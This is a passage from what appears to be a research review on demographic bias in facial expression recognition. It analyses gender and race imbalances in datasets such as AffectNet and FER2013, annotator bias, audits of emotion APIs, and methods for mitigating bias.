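Here $n_{gy}$ is the number of images of group $g$ with label $y$, $n_g$ and $n_y$ are the totals for the group and the label, $n$ is the total number of images, and $G$ and $Y$ are the numbers of groups and labels. V is 0 if every emotion has the same mix of groups. For gender, it reaches 1 only if every emotion contains only men or only women. For attributes with two groups, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as weak, 0.1 to 0.3 as medium and 0.3 to 0.5 as strong. The thresholds are lower for attributes with more groups.

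### AffectNet's angry men and happy women

In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) published the counts needed to calculate both measures for AffectNet's training set. They estimated gender and race with FairFace, a network trained on 108,501 photographs that outside annotators had sorted by apparent gender, age and race.

| Label | Women | Men | Women's share | Share of χ² |
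|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 28.1% | 46% |
| Disgust | 1,733 | 2,054 | 45.8% | 0.3% |
| Fear | 3,117 | 3,222 | 49.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 59.5% | 40% |
| Neutral | 33,708 | 40,858 | 45.2% | 8% |
| Sad | 11,175 | 14,156 | 44.1% | 4% |
| Surprise | 6,439 | 7,588 | 45.9% | 1% |
| All | 142,931 | 139,922 | 50.5% | 100% |

Women make up 50.5% of the faces, so if gender and emotion were unrelated, about 12,514 of the 24,765 angry faces would be women and 12,251 would be men. There are in fact 5,552 fewer women and 5,552 more men. Anger therefore adds

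$$\frac{5{,}552^2}{12{,}514}+\frac{5{,}552^2}{12{,}251}\approx 4{,}980$$

to χ². The total for all seven labels is about 10,747, and since there are two genders, the divisor in the formula is 1:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{10{,}747}{282{,}853}}\approx 0.195.$$

The link between gender and emotion label is of medium strength, and almost all of it comes from two labels. Anger covers only 9% of the images but contributes nearly half of χ², while the frightened faces are divided almost evenly between women and men. Of the women's faces, 56% are labelled happy and 5% angry, compared with 39% and 13% of the men's.

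In FER2013, gender is linked to emotion. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2022) used FairFace to estimate the gender of the people pictured and took emotion labels from FER+, a corrected set. Women made up 50.1% of all faces, but 36% of the angry ones and 61% of the happy ones. The effective number of genders is 2.00, the highest possible value, so the link exists without representational bias by gender.

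AffectNet's racial groups are very unequal in size, but race has a weaker link to emotion. FairFace classified 68% of the faces as White, 9% as Latino, 7% as Black, 7% as Middle Eastern, 6% as East Asian, 2% as Indian and 1% as Southeast Asian. The effective number of groups is about 3.2 out of 7. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had to leave the Indian and Southeast Asian groups out of their experiments on race because these groups had too few images of some emotions.

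V for race is about 0.04, which counts as weak, but a single value for 49 combinations can hide large differences between particular groups. Annotators labelled 11% of Middle Eastern faces angry, compared with 8.8% of White faces, 8.8% of Black faces and 4% of East Asian faces. Happy faces made up 49% of the White group and 35% of the Middle Eastern group.

### Why laboratory datasets mostly avoid the link

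In their 2023 comparison, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues considered 55 datasets and kept 20 that were available and had real photographs or video frames labelled with the six basic emotions. Eleven came from laboratories, seven from web searches and two from films. The demographics were again estimates from FairFace.

The web datasets had the widest range of people. In RAF-DB, ExpW and the newer MMAFEDB, the effective number of groups was at least 3.5 out of 7 for race and 5.7 out of 9 for age. FairFace detected only one racial group in each of three laboratory datasets (KDEF, GEMEP and WSEFEP), and JAFFE shows only Japanese women.

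The web datasets had stronger links between groups and emotions. Most of them showed weak or medium links for age, race and gender, with the strongest links for gender. Laboratory datasets had the weakest links for gender and age. The two film datasets had the weakest links for race, although those two differed a good deal from each other.

Laboratory datasets avoid the link between group and emotion by having every participant perform every expression. If six women and four men each perform all seven expressions once, every category contains the same six women and four men, so the real counts equal the expected counts and V is exactly 0. V would still be 0 if the groups were very unequal, such as nine women and one man, provided that all ten people performed every expression.

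The laboratory datasets CK, CK+, GEMEP, iSAFE and LIRIS-CSE include only certain expressions for each person, and expressions in them are linked to age and race as strongly as in the web datasets. With only a few dozen people, such links can arise by chance. If the two oldest participants both performed anger and neither performed happiness, the dataset will link age to anger.

A V of 0 in the laboratory is also no evidence of how often men and women look angry elsewhere, because the experimenter decided how many angry faces each person would make.

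Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cautiously recommend ExpW as the least biased of the web datasets. But East Asian and Indian faces were much rarer than expected among its angry faces, and Indian faces were also rare among its surprised ones.

### What one overall bias score hides

*Faces of Fairness*, a 2025 study that was later revised, comes from the University of Denver laboratory that made AffectNet. It applied seven metrics to four datasets and averaged the results into a single score for each, from 0% (no bias) to 100% (maximum bias). The scores ranged from 27.9% for FER2013 to 30.4% for AffectNet, with ExpW at 29.5% and RAF-DB at 30.1%. In all four datasets, race had the highest average of the three attributes and gender the lowest.

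Three of the seven metrics supply between 85% and 91% of each dataset's average score. One of them, label skewness, measures how unevenly the emotion labels are spread within each group. It is high when a dataset has many happy faces, whichever groups they belong to. If AffectNet's men and women had the same mix of emotions, its skewness for gender would still be about 55%, almost the same as the reported 54%. FER2013 has more even emotion categories, and its skewness averages 37% across the three attributes, compared with 55% for AffectNet. That difference alone is large enough to produce the gap between their overall scores.

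The other two influential metrics are meant to measure how much a person's group reveals about the emotion label. *Faces of Fairness* reports values of 33% and 63% for gender in AffectNet, but applying the published formulas to the table of men and women above gives about 2% and 5%. The paper used different software to estimate gender, but that could hardly explain the gap, so its values may not have come from the formulas as printed.

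Both metrics also rise with the number of groups in all four datasets, from gender (two groups) to age (four) to race (six). Race may therefore rank as the most biased attribute partly because the software has more categories for it. Two other metrics directly compare how emotions are distributed in different groups, and race does not rank first on either of them in any dataset. Age ranks first in most cases, and gender ranks first on one of the two metrics in ExpW.

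The overall score also does not capture representational bias. If every group had the same mix of emotions, none of the seven metrics would change with the sizes of the groups, so a dataset with 99% white faces could get the same score as one with equal numbers from each group. The simple counts in *Faces of Fairness* are more informative here, with 59% of the faces in the four datasets together classed as White and 2% as Indian.

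Averaging can reverse a ranking. FER2013 has the lowest overall score but the highest score for gender. ExpW, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommended, has the largest difference between men's and women's emotion labels on the most direct of the seven metrics. A developer worried about a particular group or emotion would learn more from a table of counts than from any of these scores.

### When the demographic software disagrees

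All these results rely on estimated demographics, and different programs give very different estimates. The Microsoft software used by Mollahosseini and colleagues classed 49% of a sample of AffectNet faces as men and almost 11% as children under ten. *Faces of Fairness* used DeepFace on four datasets combined and reported 62% men and only 0.3% aged 15 or under.

The other three datasets cannot explain the difference. AffectNet supplies about 70% of the combined training images. If 49% of its faces are men, about 93% of the faces in the other datasets would have to be men for the total to reach 62%, but FairFace found that FER2013 is evenly balanced between men and women. Similarly, AffectNet's young children alone should make up 7% or 8% of the combined images.

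*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it used two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to classify the same 79,902 faces. The faces came from a random sample of images in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. FairFace classed 57% to 61% of the faces as men, depending on the part of the collection, while DeepFace classed over 70% as men. FairFace also classed more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did.

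FairFace is probably a better guide than DeepFace. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested both programs on generated faces whose intended gender and race were known. FairFace was right about gender for over 99% of them and about race for around 95%, compared with 93% and 88% for DeepFace. Generated faces may be easier to classify than photographs, though, because image generators tend to draw people who obviously fit the description. FairFace's results also match those of Microsoft's software in showing about as many men as women in AffectNet. However, *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites tests in which commercial programs, including Microsoft's, made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women.

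Most of AffectNet's faces are white, even allowing for these disagreements. According to the LAION-5B study, FairFace identifies race correctly for 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of others. At those rates, the white share of AffectNet would be about 63% if FairFace had labelled every misclassified non-white face as white, and about 73% if it had never made that mistake.

The link between gender and emotion also holds in the combined data in *Faces of Fairness*, where women are 38% of all faces, 48% of the happy ones and 17% of the angry ones. Cramér's V is about 0.20, nearly the same as the figure from FairFace for AffectNet, even though the two programs disagree widely about the number of men.

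This is possible because a program that mistakes some women for men lowers women's measured share in every category. If DeepFace had misread a quarter of AffectNet's women regardless of expression, it would have counted women as 38% of all faces, 45% of the happy ones and 21% of the angry ones. The observed gap between happy and angry faces is wider. The other datasets may have a stronger link between gender and expression, or DeepFace may mistake angry women for men more often than it does smiling women, which would exaggerate the link.

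FairFace seems less prone to this error. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on generated faces showing six emotions, and it recognised the intended gender at least 97% of the time for each emotion. Nobody has published a similar test on AffectNet's photographs, where the true gender is unknown.

Other conclusions are much less secure, because the overall balance of men and women and the number of children both depend on the program used. DeepFace found hardly any children in AffectNet and Microsoft's software found plenty, so neither result is a safe basis for saying whether the dataset lacks them. A few hundred faces from people who had given their ages would help to settle the question.

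### Gender and race judged from appearance

Better software would remove some of these errors, but it would still be estimating how people look to others. Annotators, rather than the people pictured, labelled FairFace's training photographs. They had to choose male or female for each face, which can misrepresent transgender and non-binary people. They also had to choose one of seven races, even for a person whose parents came from two groups.

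Some racial categories are hard to judge from a face. In a test by Wei and colleagues, 19 people correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The researchers had already merged those last three groups into "Others" because FairFace was much less accurate on Latino and Indian faces than on White, Black and Asian ones. Merging makes the counts more reliable but hides how each group is treated.

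Dominguez-Catena and colleagues (2022) defend the use of apparent categories on the grounds that an expression model has no access to anyone's identity either, so if it treats men and women differently, it must do so based on how they look. This is a good argument for using the estimates to look for patterns in large groups, but not for treating them as facts about individuals or for claiming how many Latino people, for example, are in a dataset.

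Patterns such as the high share of angry labels among AffectNet's Middle Eastern faces need careful interpretation. The same pattern appears in the four combined datasets when DeepFace assigns the groups, with about 11% of Middle Eastern faces labelled angry, compared with 8% of White ones. But DeepFace also classed 86% of the Middle Eastern faces as men, compared with 56% of the White ones, and men's faces are labelled angry more often across all groups combined. The gender difference alone would account for about two of the three percentage points. The rest could reflect the pictures, the annotators or the software, which may be more likely to class a face as Middle Eastern if it has a beard or heavy eyebrows.

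### When a difference between groups is bias

The metrics count any link between a group and an emotion as bias, whatever caused it. *Faces of Fairness* defines bias as any measurable imbalance or dependency in the data. This makes bias easy to calculate, but a dataset that accurately recorded a difference between groups would also count as biased.

Some differences between groups are probably real. ExpW has fewer disgusted faces of children under three than expected, which may simply reflect how babies behave in front of a camera. It also has fewer happy faces of children that age than expected, which is much harder to explain by their behaviour because so many family photographs show smiling babies.

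The possible causes of unequal hit rates could also explain why AffectNet links men with anger and women with happiness. These causes are the annotators, the pictures people choose to publish, and the search results, which depend partly on the words in the queries. The difference could also be real, if women smile more often than men and men look angry more often than women.

The LAION-5B study helps test whether emotion search queries cause the links between gender and emotion, because nobody collected its images by searching for emotions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured the link between a particular group and emotion with Ducher's Z, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. In LAION-5B, it was 0.42 for men and anger, and 0.19 for women and happiness. The same formula gives 0.44 and 0.18 for AffectNet, whose images were found through emotion queries. The links are about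 equally strong in both datasets, so these queries are unlikely to be the main cause.

The LAION-5B faces had no emotion labels, so the team assigned them with Emo-AffectNet, a model that is 66% accurate on AffectNet's own test images. If the model is biased towards labelling men as angry, it would produce a link between men and anger in any large collection of faces. The images also come from the web, so the results cannot separate how people look from which pictures they publish.

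Comparing faces with the same action units would show whether annotators contribute to the gender difference in emotion labels. Trained coders who had not seen the labels could find, say, 500 men and 500 women in AffectNet with a lowered brow and pressed lips. If annotators had labelled more of the men angry and more of the women sad, the labels would be biased. If they had labelled both groups alike, the difference would come from which faces were included in the dataset. To find out whether the difference reflects everyday behaviour, researchers would need images that nobody had selected, such as recordings of the same people throughout an ordinary day.

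Whether a dataset should keep a real difference between groups depends on how it will be used. A researcher studying how often men and women smile in published photographs needs the original proportions. A developer whose system judges one face at a time has good reason to balance the categories, even if women do smile more, because a woman's gender doesn't show whether she is smiling at that moment.

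## How dataset and annotator bias reaches model predictions

A model can learn a link between gender and emotion from the composition of its training set or from the annotators' labels. If most of the angry faces in the set are men's, the model can learn that men are more likely to be angry. If annotators label a lowered brow as anger on a man but sadness on a woman, the model can learn to do the same. A dataset can have both problems, and balancing the number of men and women under each emotion label only helps with the first.

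### How a skewed dataset teaches a shortcut

Training rewards a network for predicting the labels, and anything visible in the picture can help, including signs of gender. For a face with expression $e$ and apparent gender $g$, the probability of label $y$ is

$$P(y \mid e, g) \propto P(e \mid y, g)\,P(y \mid g).$$

The first factor is how often faces of that gender with that label show the expression. The second is how often faces of that gender have that label.

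AffectNet's training set has 17,803 angry men and 14,156 sad men, but 6,962 angry women and 11,175 sad women. Among faces labelled either angry or sad, 56% of the men's and 38% of the women's are therefore labelled angry. If an expression were equally common among angry and sad faces, a model that had learned these proportions would label it angry on a man and sad on a woman. The effect should be smaller for clear expressions, where the expression itself has more influence on the prediction than the proportions do.

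If a dataset has few women but the same mix of emotion labels for women and men, gender does not help to predict the label, so the network has no gender shortcut to learn. The dataset may still have too few women's faces for the network to learn to recognise their expressions well.

### Models trained on deliberately skewed data

In 2022, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested how dataset bias affects model predictions using FER+, the relabelled version of FER2013. They balanced men and women within every emotion, then removed all the women's angry faces from the training data. The resulting models recognised 81% of men's angry faces in the test set but only 52% of women's, a gap of 29 percentage points, compared with 3 points for models trained on balanced data. Removing men's happy faces produced a gap of 15 points in women's favour.

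Smaller imbalances had no clear effect, which suggested a "safe zone" that extended down to about 44% women for anger and about 38% men for happiness. In FER+ itself, 36% of the angry faces are women, which is outside the zone, and 39% of the happy faces are men, which is just inside it. But the gender gap also varied by several points between training runs, so a small effect would have been hard to see even after averaging ten runs.

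In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on AffectNet, using 88 skewed datasets of about 117,000 images each, and found no safe level of imbalance. They suggest that larger datasets may make models more sensitive to small imbalances.

They also compared two ways of leaving women out of the training set. Models trained only on men's faces were 24 points worse at recognising anger in women than in men, but the average gap over all seven categories was only 6 points. When women made up half of every category except anger, which had only men, the gap for anger was 44 points. Replacing about 55,000 of the men's faces with women's nearly doubled the gap because none of those women were labelled angry, so the models could learn to avoid that label for women.

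For most emotions, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the imbalance. In AffectNet itself, women make up 28% of the angry faces, which on that basis would produce a gap of about 18 points for anger if the other categories were balanced.

In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues extended the method to race and to imbalances in two emotions at once. They resampled AffectNet to vary the share of women in the gender experiments and of White people in the race experiments. They changed that group's share equally across all emotions, only among happy faces, or in opposite directions among angry and sad faces. They made datasets with eleven levels of bias for each of the six combinations, 66 in total, and trained a standard ResNet50 model three times on each, producing 198 models. Datasets for the same attribute had the same size and mix of emotions, so neither could explain the differences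 between models.

The team measured the models' bias in seven ways. All seven had a rank correlation above 0.53 with Cramér's V, the measure of stereotypical bias in the training data. The highest, 0.70, was for a measure of how differently a model distributes its predictions between groups. Correlations with representational bias were all weaker than 0.15.

The second result partly reflects the experimental design. Two of the three sets of experiments mainly varied stereotypical bias, and the datasets with the most representational bias had no stereotypical bias. When the team looked only at the experiments that varied representational bias, its correlation with one measure of model bias rose to 0.83. Representational bias therefore reaches the model, but its effect is smaller than that of stereotypical bias. The correlations compare rankings, so the gaps in the two gender studies are better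 evidence of the size of the effects.

Cramér's V is also a poor predictor of how biased a model will be on a particular emotion. For the 2024 training set with no angry women, V is only about 0.24, because angry faces make up just 6% of the images. AffectNet itself has a V of 0.195. In *Biased Heritage*, skewing anger and sadness together generally produced more biased models than skewing happiness alone, even though V was lower for anger and sadness.

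### Balancing the dataset

The experiments suggest balancing the groups within each emotion rather than across the dataset as a whole. Women make up 50.5% of AffectNet, but most of its angry faces are men's.

Developers can balance AffectNet's training set by gender and still keep 83% of it if they discard surplus images until every emotion has as many women as men. Doing the same for race keeps only 26%, even if they leave out the Indian and Southeast Asian groups, and each of the other five groups would have 173 disgusted faces.

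Removing that many images could reduce accuracy more than balancing improves it. In the gender experiments in *Biased Heritage*, skewed datasets raised the error rate by up to 5% compared with a balanced dataset of the same size. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues take this as evidence that fairness and accuracy can improve together. But the error rate was 8% higher in the race experiments than in the gender ones, which they attribute to smaller training sets (about 15,000 images instead of 117,000). Developers with a very uneven dataset may do better to keep all the images and give more weight to the rare combinations, or to collect more pictures of angry women and disgusted Black people.

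Leaving groups out of a dataset is still a problem, even though representational bias has the weaker effect. A model may perform adequately on average for underrepresented groups and still fail on one emotion, as the 24-point gap for angry women shows. Developers also can't use a dataset with hardly any Indian faces to check how well the model works on them.

All these experiments measured errors against the datasets' own labels, so they could not detect whether a model had learned the annotators' biases.

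### Do annotators label men and women differently?

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, compared the labels of men and women who made the same facial movements. Their definition is that labels are unbiased if, among faces with the same action units, the chance of being labelled happy does not depend on gender:

$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AUs}, \text{man}) = P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AUs}, \text{woman}).$$

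The OpenFace toolkit automatically detected the two movements used for happiness, AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12 (pulled-up lip corners). The table shows how often faces with both movements were labelled "happy".

| Dataset | Source | Men | Women | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7 |
| Chicago Face Database | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% | +0.6 |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% | +6.9 |
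| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% | +9.7 |
| AffectNet (labelled by hand) | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% | +8.2 |

The differences were statistically significant in the three web datasets but not in the laboratory datasets. In the web datasets, men were more likely to be labelled angry than women with the same action units. Younger people were generally more likely to be labelled happy than older people. Chen and Joo found no systematic difference by race, but the datasets had too few non-white faces to test this well.

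RAF-DB has the largest gap in the table, even though about forty people labelled each image. This is consistent with the annotators sharing a bias, which collecting more labels per image cannot remove.

Laboratory sets like KDEF are useful for comparison because their labels do not depend on annotators, but they are small. Among faces in the Chicago database with AU12 but not AU6, 49% of women and 38% of men were labelled "happy". That gap is almost as large as the one in AffectNet (73% of women and 61% of men), but it was not statistically significant.

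### The assumption that action units are measured fairly

Chen and Joo's conclusion depends on OpenFace making the same kinds of errors for men and women. They tested OpenFace on 24,600 EmotioNet images whose action units experts had coded. Its accuracy for AU12 was 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women, so they treated it as unbiased.

When women smile more often than men in the pictures, a smile detector that is about equally accurate for both can still be wrong about a larger share of the smiles it reports in men. Suppose 40% of the men and 56% of the women have pulled-up lip corners, which is close to the shares labelled happy in AffectNet, and the detector finds 85% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of other faces, regardless of gender. It would be about 88% accurate for men and 87% for women, but 85% of the smiles it detected in men would be real, compared with 92% in women.

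If annotators had no gender bias and labelled 90% of real smiles and 10% of other faces as happy, they would label 78% of the men and 83% of the women with a detected smile as happy. This 5-point gap would come entirely from detection errors. In AffectNet, the gap for faces with a detected AU12 was 8 points (70% against 78%), so detection errors could explain a good part of it.

OpenFace's results show a slight sign of this problem. Its F1 score for AU12, a measure that ignores faces correctly classified as not showing AU12, was 0.83 for men and 0.87 for women.

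Annotation bias is still plausible, because Chen and Joo cite psychological experiments in which observers rated women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense, and detected anger more quickly on men's faces. The size of the bias in AffectNet is much less certain. A better test would be to have annotators label EmotioNet's expert-coded images, so that detection errors could not affect the result.

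### Does the bias reach the model?

Chen and Joo trained a network to recognise happiness from ExpW, then tested it on laboratory photographs in which the same share of women and men, 36.3%, were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy.

They then changed some of ExpW's labels at random until men and women with the same action units were equally likely to be labelled happy. A network trained on the new labels classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy. However, they also describe training this second network on a subset with equal numbers for each combination of gender and action units, so part of the improvement could have come from this balancing rather than from the relabelling.

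Changing labels at random also introduces new errors, so Chen and Joo proposed a method that leaves the labels alone. During training, it takes three faces at a time: $x_i$ and $x_j$, which have the same action units, and $x_k$, which has different ones. It adds the penalty

$$\big[\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_k)\rVert^2+\alpha\big]_+,$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's internal description of a face and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The penalty disappears once the two faces with matching movements are closer together than the mismatched pair by a margin $\alpha$. A smiling man and a smiling woman should then end up with similar descriptions, even if their labels differ.

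Over five runs, the average difference between the shares of women and men called happy fell from 5.9 points to 0.6. The best of four existing methods left a difference of 2.9 points. With a smaller network and less training data, the new method reduced the difference only from 7.9 points to 2.8. Results varied by two or three points between runs. Because the method relies on OpenFace, any errors OpenFace makes in reading a group's expressions would carry over to the model.

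A model can also spread its bias by labelling new images. AffectNet's makers used a network trained on the hand-labelled half to label about 540,000 more images. Among faces in which OpenFace detected neither AU6 nor AU12, the network labelled 24% of women and 15% of men happy. Human annotators labelled 13% of women and 9% of men happy in the hand-labelled images that met the same condition.

### Audits of emotion scores by race

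In the best-known audit of commercial systems, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both services rated Black players' emotions as more negative than white players'. According to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry on average, and Microsoft rated them as three times as contemptuous.

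Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when Rhue compared players who smiled to the same degree. With Microsoft, the difference was largest for ambiguous expressions but disappeared as the smile widened, as one would expect if the model relied on what it had learned about a group when the expression gave little information.

Rhue's sample was small, at 400 photographs according to *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020). A score three times higher than another can also still be low. Rhue's results are good evidence that the two services scored these players differently, but they do not show whether dataset composition, annotation or something else caused the difference.

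Khan and Stinson audited two research models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB. They ran both on FairFace, sampled the predictions, and checked which of the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were actually smiling or neutral.

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
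| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

Every other group differed significantly from White faces in its share of neutral faces, and every group except Latino differed significantly in its share of smiling faces. Middle Eastern faces were significantly more often neutral (51.4%) than White faces, but not significantly more often smiling.

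Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce the same share of smiling faces in every group. That would only be true if the groups smiled equally often in FairFace, and they do not report smile rates by race. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 6% of smiling faces and 20% of other faces, whatever the person's race, and that half of the White faces are smiling but 62% of the Black ones are:

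| | 1,000 White faces | 1,000 Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 500 | 620 |
| Smiling faces labelled negative (6%) | 30 | 37 |
| Other faces | 500 | 380 |
| Other faces labelled negative (20%) | 100 | 76 |
| Smiling share of negative labels | 23% | 33% |

This reproduces the reported figures for White and Black faces without any racial bias in the error rates. To reproduce the figure for Southeast Asian faces, about 66% of them would have to be smiling.

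The neutral faces are harder to explain this way. Only 16% of the Black faces with a negative label were neither smiling nor neutral, compared with 44% of the White ones. For equal error rates to explain this too, the ratio of frowns, scowls and similar expressions to neutral faces would have to be about four times lower among FairFace's Black faces than among its White ones. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the two results together make racial bias more plausible than the smiling figures do alone.

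A more direct test would be to run the model on 1,000 smiling faces from each group and count how many it labels as negative. Repeating this with neutral faces would show whether the model also labels them as angry or sad.

Khan and Stinson suspect the cause is a shortage of dark-skinned people in the training data, since only 4% of the faces they sampled from the two datasets had the darkest skin tones. The experiments on AffectNet suggest that a shortage alone usually has a modest effect, but they did not establish how well that holds for race. Annotation bias is another possible cause, which Chen and Joo could not rule out because their data were too skewed.

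### Attempts to reduce the bias

Xu and colleagues made an early comparison of two remedies for bias, using RAF-DB, which has labels for gender, race and age. One gave the network the person's demographic group as an additional input. The other, called disentangling, penalised the network if its description of a face could be used to predict gender, race or age. They averaged each group's accuracy over the seven emotions, then measured fairness as the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest.

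Across the six combinations of gender and race, fairness was 75% with an ordinary network, 85% with one that took the group as an input and 88% with one that used disentangling. These networks also trained on rotated, mirrored and contrast-adjusted copies of the images, which made the ordinary network more accurate but no fairer.

Disentangling raised the fairness score mostly by lowering accuracy for Black women, the best-recognised group, from 87.6% to 74.6%. Accuracy for Asian women, the worst-recognised group, rose from 65.6% to 69.0%. If accuracy for Black women had stayed the same, the fairness score would have risen only to about 79%.

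Even these changes may be mostly due to chance. RAF-DB's test set had five frightened, six disgusted and ten angry Black faces, counting men and women together. Classifying one more of the frightened faces correctly would raise accuracy for fear on Black faces by 20 percentage points.

AffectNet's usual test images have a similar problem with age. Hu, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, found that they include only 27 people aged 70 or over. If a model recognises 60% of those faces, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Hu and colleagues pooled the public images and split them again, creating a test set of 87,710 images with 1,061 people in that age group. This makes differences between groups much easier to measure, but the emotion labels are unchanged.

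*Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a more recent trial, examined age and found that models were particularly poor at recognising neutral, sad and angry expressions on elderly people's faces. Three changes to training improved accuracy for this group: learning a related task alongside expression, adding another kind of input to the image, and weighting errors by age. Approximate age labels were enough, which is encouraging because most datasets have only age estimates made by software.

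Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) studied bias in face recognition, which identifies people instead of classifying their expressions. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, they report that training on balanced groups also leaves some of the bias in place. They reduced it further by controlling which faces the network compared during training, much as Chen and Joo did for expressions. The 2026 review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* still lists uneven recognition by age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone among the field's open problems.

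### Multimodal models

*Faces of Fairness* also compared seven models on its four combined datasets. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and ViT, another transformer-based model, had the highest overall bias. Two older designs, ResNet and XceptionNet, had the lowest.

The average difference between racial groups was similar across models. On a measure that combines correct detections and false alarms, it was 6.2 points for CLIP, 6.9 for ViT and 5.4 for ResNet. CLIP was the least accurate of the seven models, recognising only 9% of disgusted faces, and had received only brief additional training on expressions. These results provide little evidence about multimodal models that answer questions about a face in ordinary language.

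*Reading Smiles* (2025) notes that such models can recognise basic emotions without training on expression datasets. But avoiding AffectNet's labels does not guarantee unbiased answers, because a model can also learn links between groups and emotions from ordinary web pictures and their captions.

*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five models that accept images and text, using questions about personality instead of emotion. The models were more likely to attribute negative traits to men than to women, and to people with darker skin than to those with lighter skin. The results for race were less consistent. Three models associated Black people more with negative traits than with positive ones, while the other two did the opposite. An audit of one model may therefore be a poor guide to bias in another.

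*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) swapped or removed the gender in written descriptions of people and asked models including GPT-5 to name the emotion. Nothing else in the descriptions changed, so differences between men's and women's situations could not explain a different answer. This design would also work for faces.

Image editing allows a similar test with photographs. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered people's apparent age in generated versions of their faces, and a smile detector's classification changed from "smiling" to "not smiling" for 7% of the images. To test a multimodal model, researchers could edit a face to look like a man or a woman, have expert coders check that the action units had not changed, and prompt the model to label the emotion in each version. This would measure the model's bias without relying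 on annotators' emotion labels.

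## Posed, acted, stock and generated faces

Many faces on the web show posed expressions, though makers of scraped datasets often describe their images as natural. A posed expression is one that a person makes on purpose for a camera or a role, as when a model in a stock photo clutches her hair in front of a laptop or an actor screams in a film still. An expression is spontaneous if it arises without such intent.

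### Why emotion searches find posed faces

An image search for an emotion word favours pictures that somebody made to illustrate that word, because search engines find pictures largely through the words near them. Someone who photographs a friend losing his temper will probably not publish the picture, and if he does, the caption is more likely to name the friend or the occasion than to contain "angry man". A stock photographer wants editors looking for an illustration of anger to find her picture, so she has good reason to put "angry" and "furious" in the title and to ask the model for a scowl that readers can recognise in a thumbnail.

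Mollahosseini and colleagues probably strengthened this tendency when they chose queries for AffectNet, because the native speakers preferred queries whose results visibly showed the intended emotion. But they also tried to keep stock photos out by compiling a list of popular stock-photo websites and dropping all search results from them, because the images there were "posed unnaturally" and mostly had watermarks.

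The filter excludes pictures based on the website they appear on. If a dentist buys a stock photo of a laughing woman for a website, the photo appears there without a watermark and passes the filter. Film stills and publicity portraits also pass. Mollahosseini and colleagues do not name the excluded sites or report how many results they dropped.

FER2013 seems to have had no such filter, because Goodfellow and colleagues mention none when they describe the steps from the search to the contest files. The labellers removed incorrect images, but a photo of a model scowling on request is not an incorrect result for "enraged". Nobody can apply the filter now using the contest files, because they contain no web addresses and a watermark would be hard to spot in an image of 48 by 48 pixels.

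Mollahosseini and colleagues mention no stock-photo filter for FER-Wild, but its annotators put faces with a watermark across them in the "No-face" category, which would have removed some stock pictures.

### How posed expressions differ from spontaneous ones

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) compared nine databases of posed expressions with five of spontaneous ones. All 14 contain videos recorded in laboratories. In the spontaneous databases, people reacted to films or tasks meant to provoke an emotion.

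The team asked 124 people to rate a sample of 162 videos on seven-point scales. Posed expressions scored higher than spontaneous ones for intensity (4.5 against 3.7) and lower for naturalness (3.7 against 4.9). Software then measured how closely the action units in 3,812 videos matched the standard combination for each emotion, such as anger or fear. Posed expressions matched more closely, with an average score of 51 against 34 for spontaneous ones.

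Smiles are the best-studied case. *Differences in Facial Expressions between Spontaneous and Posed Smiles* (2020) found stronger cheek raising (AU6) in spontaneous smiles and stronger upward pulling of the lip corners (AU12) in posed ones. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* lists duration and smoothness among the differences that earlier studies had reported between the two kinds of smile.

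A still image can show which muscles are active and whether one side of the mouth is higher than the other, but not how quickly a smile appeared, how long it lasted or whether it grew smoothly. Annotators of scraped photographs therefore lack some of the best evidence for telling posed and spontaneous expressions apart.

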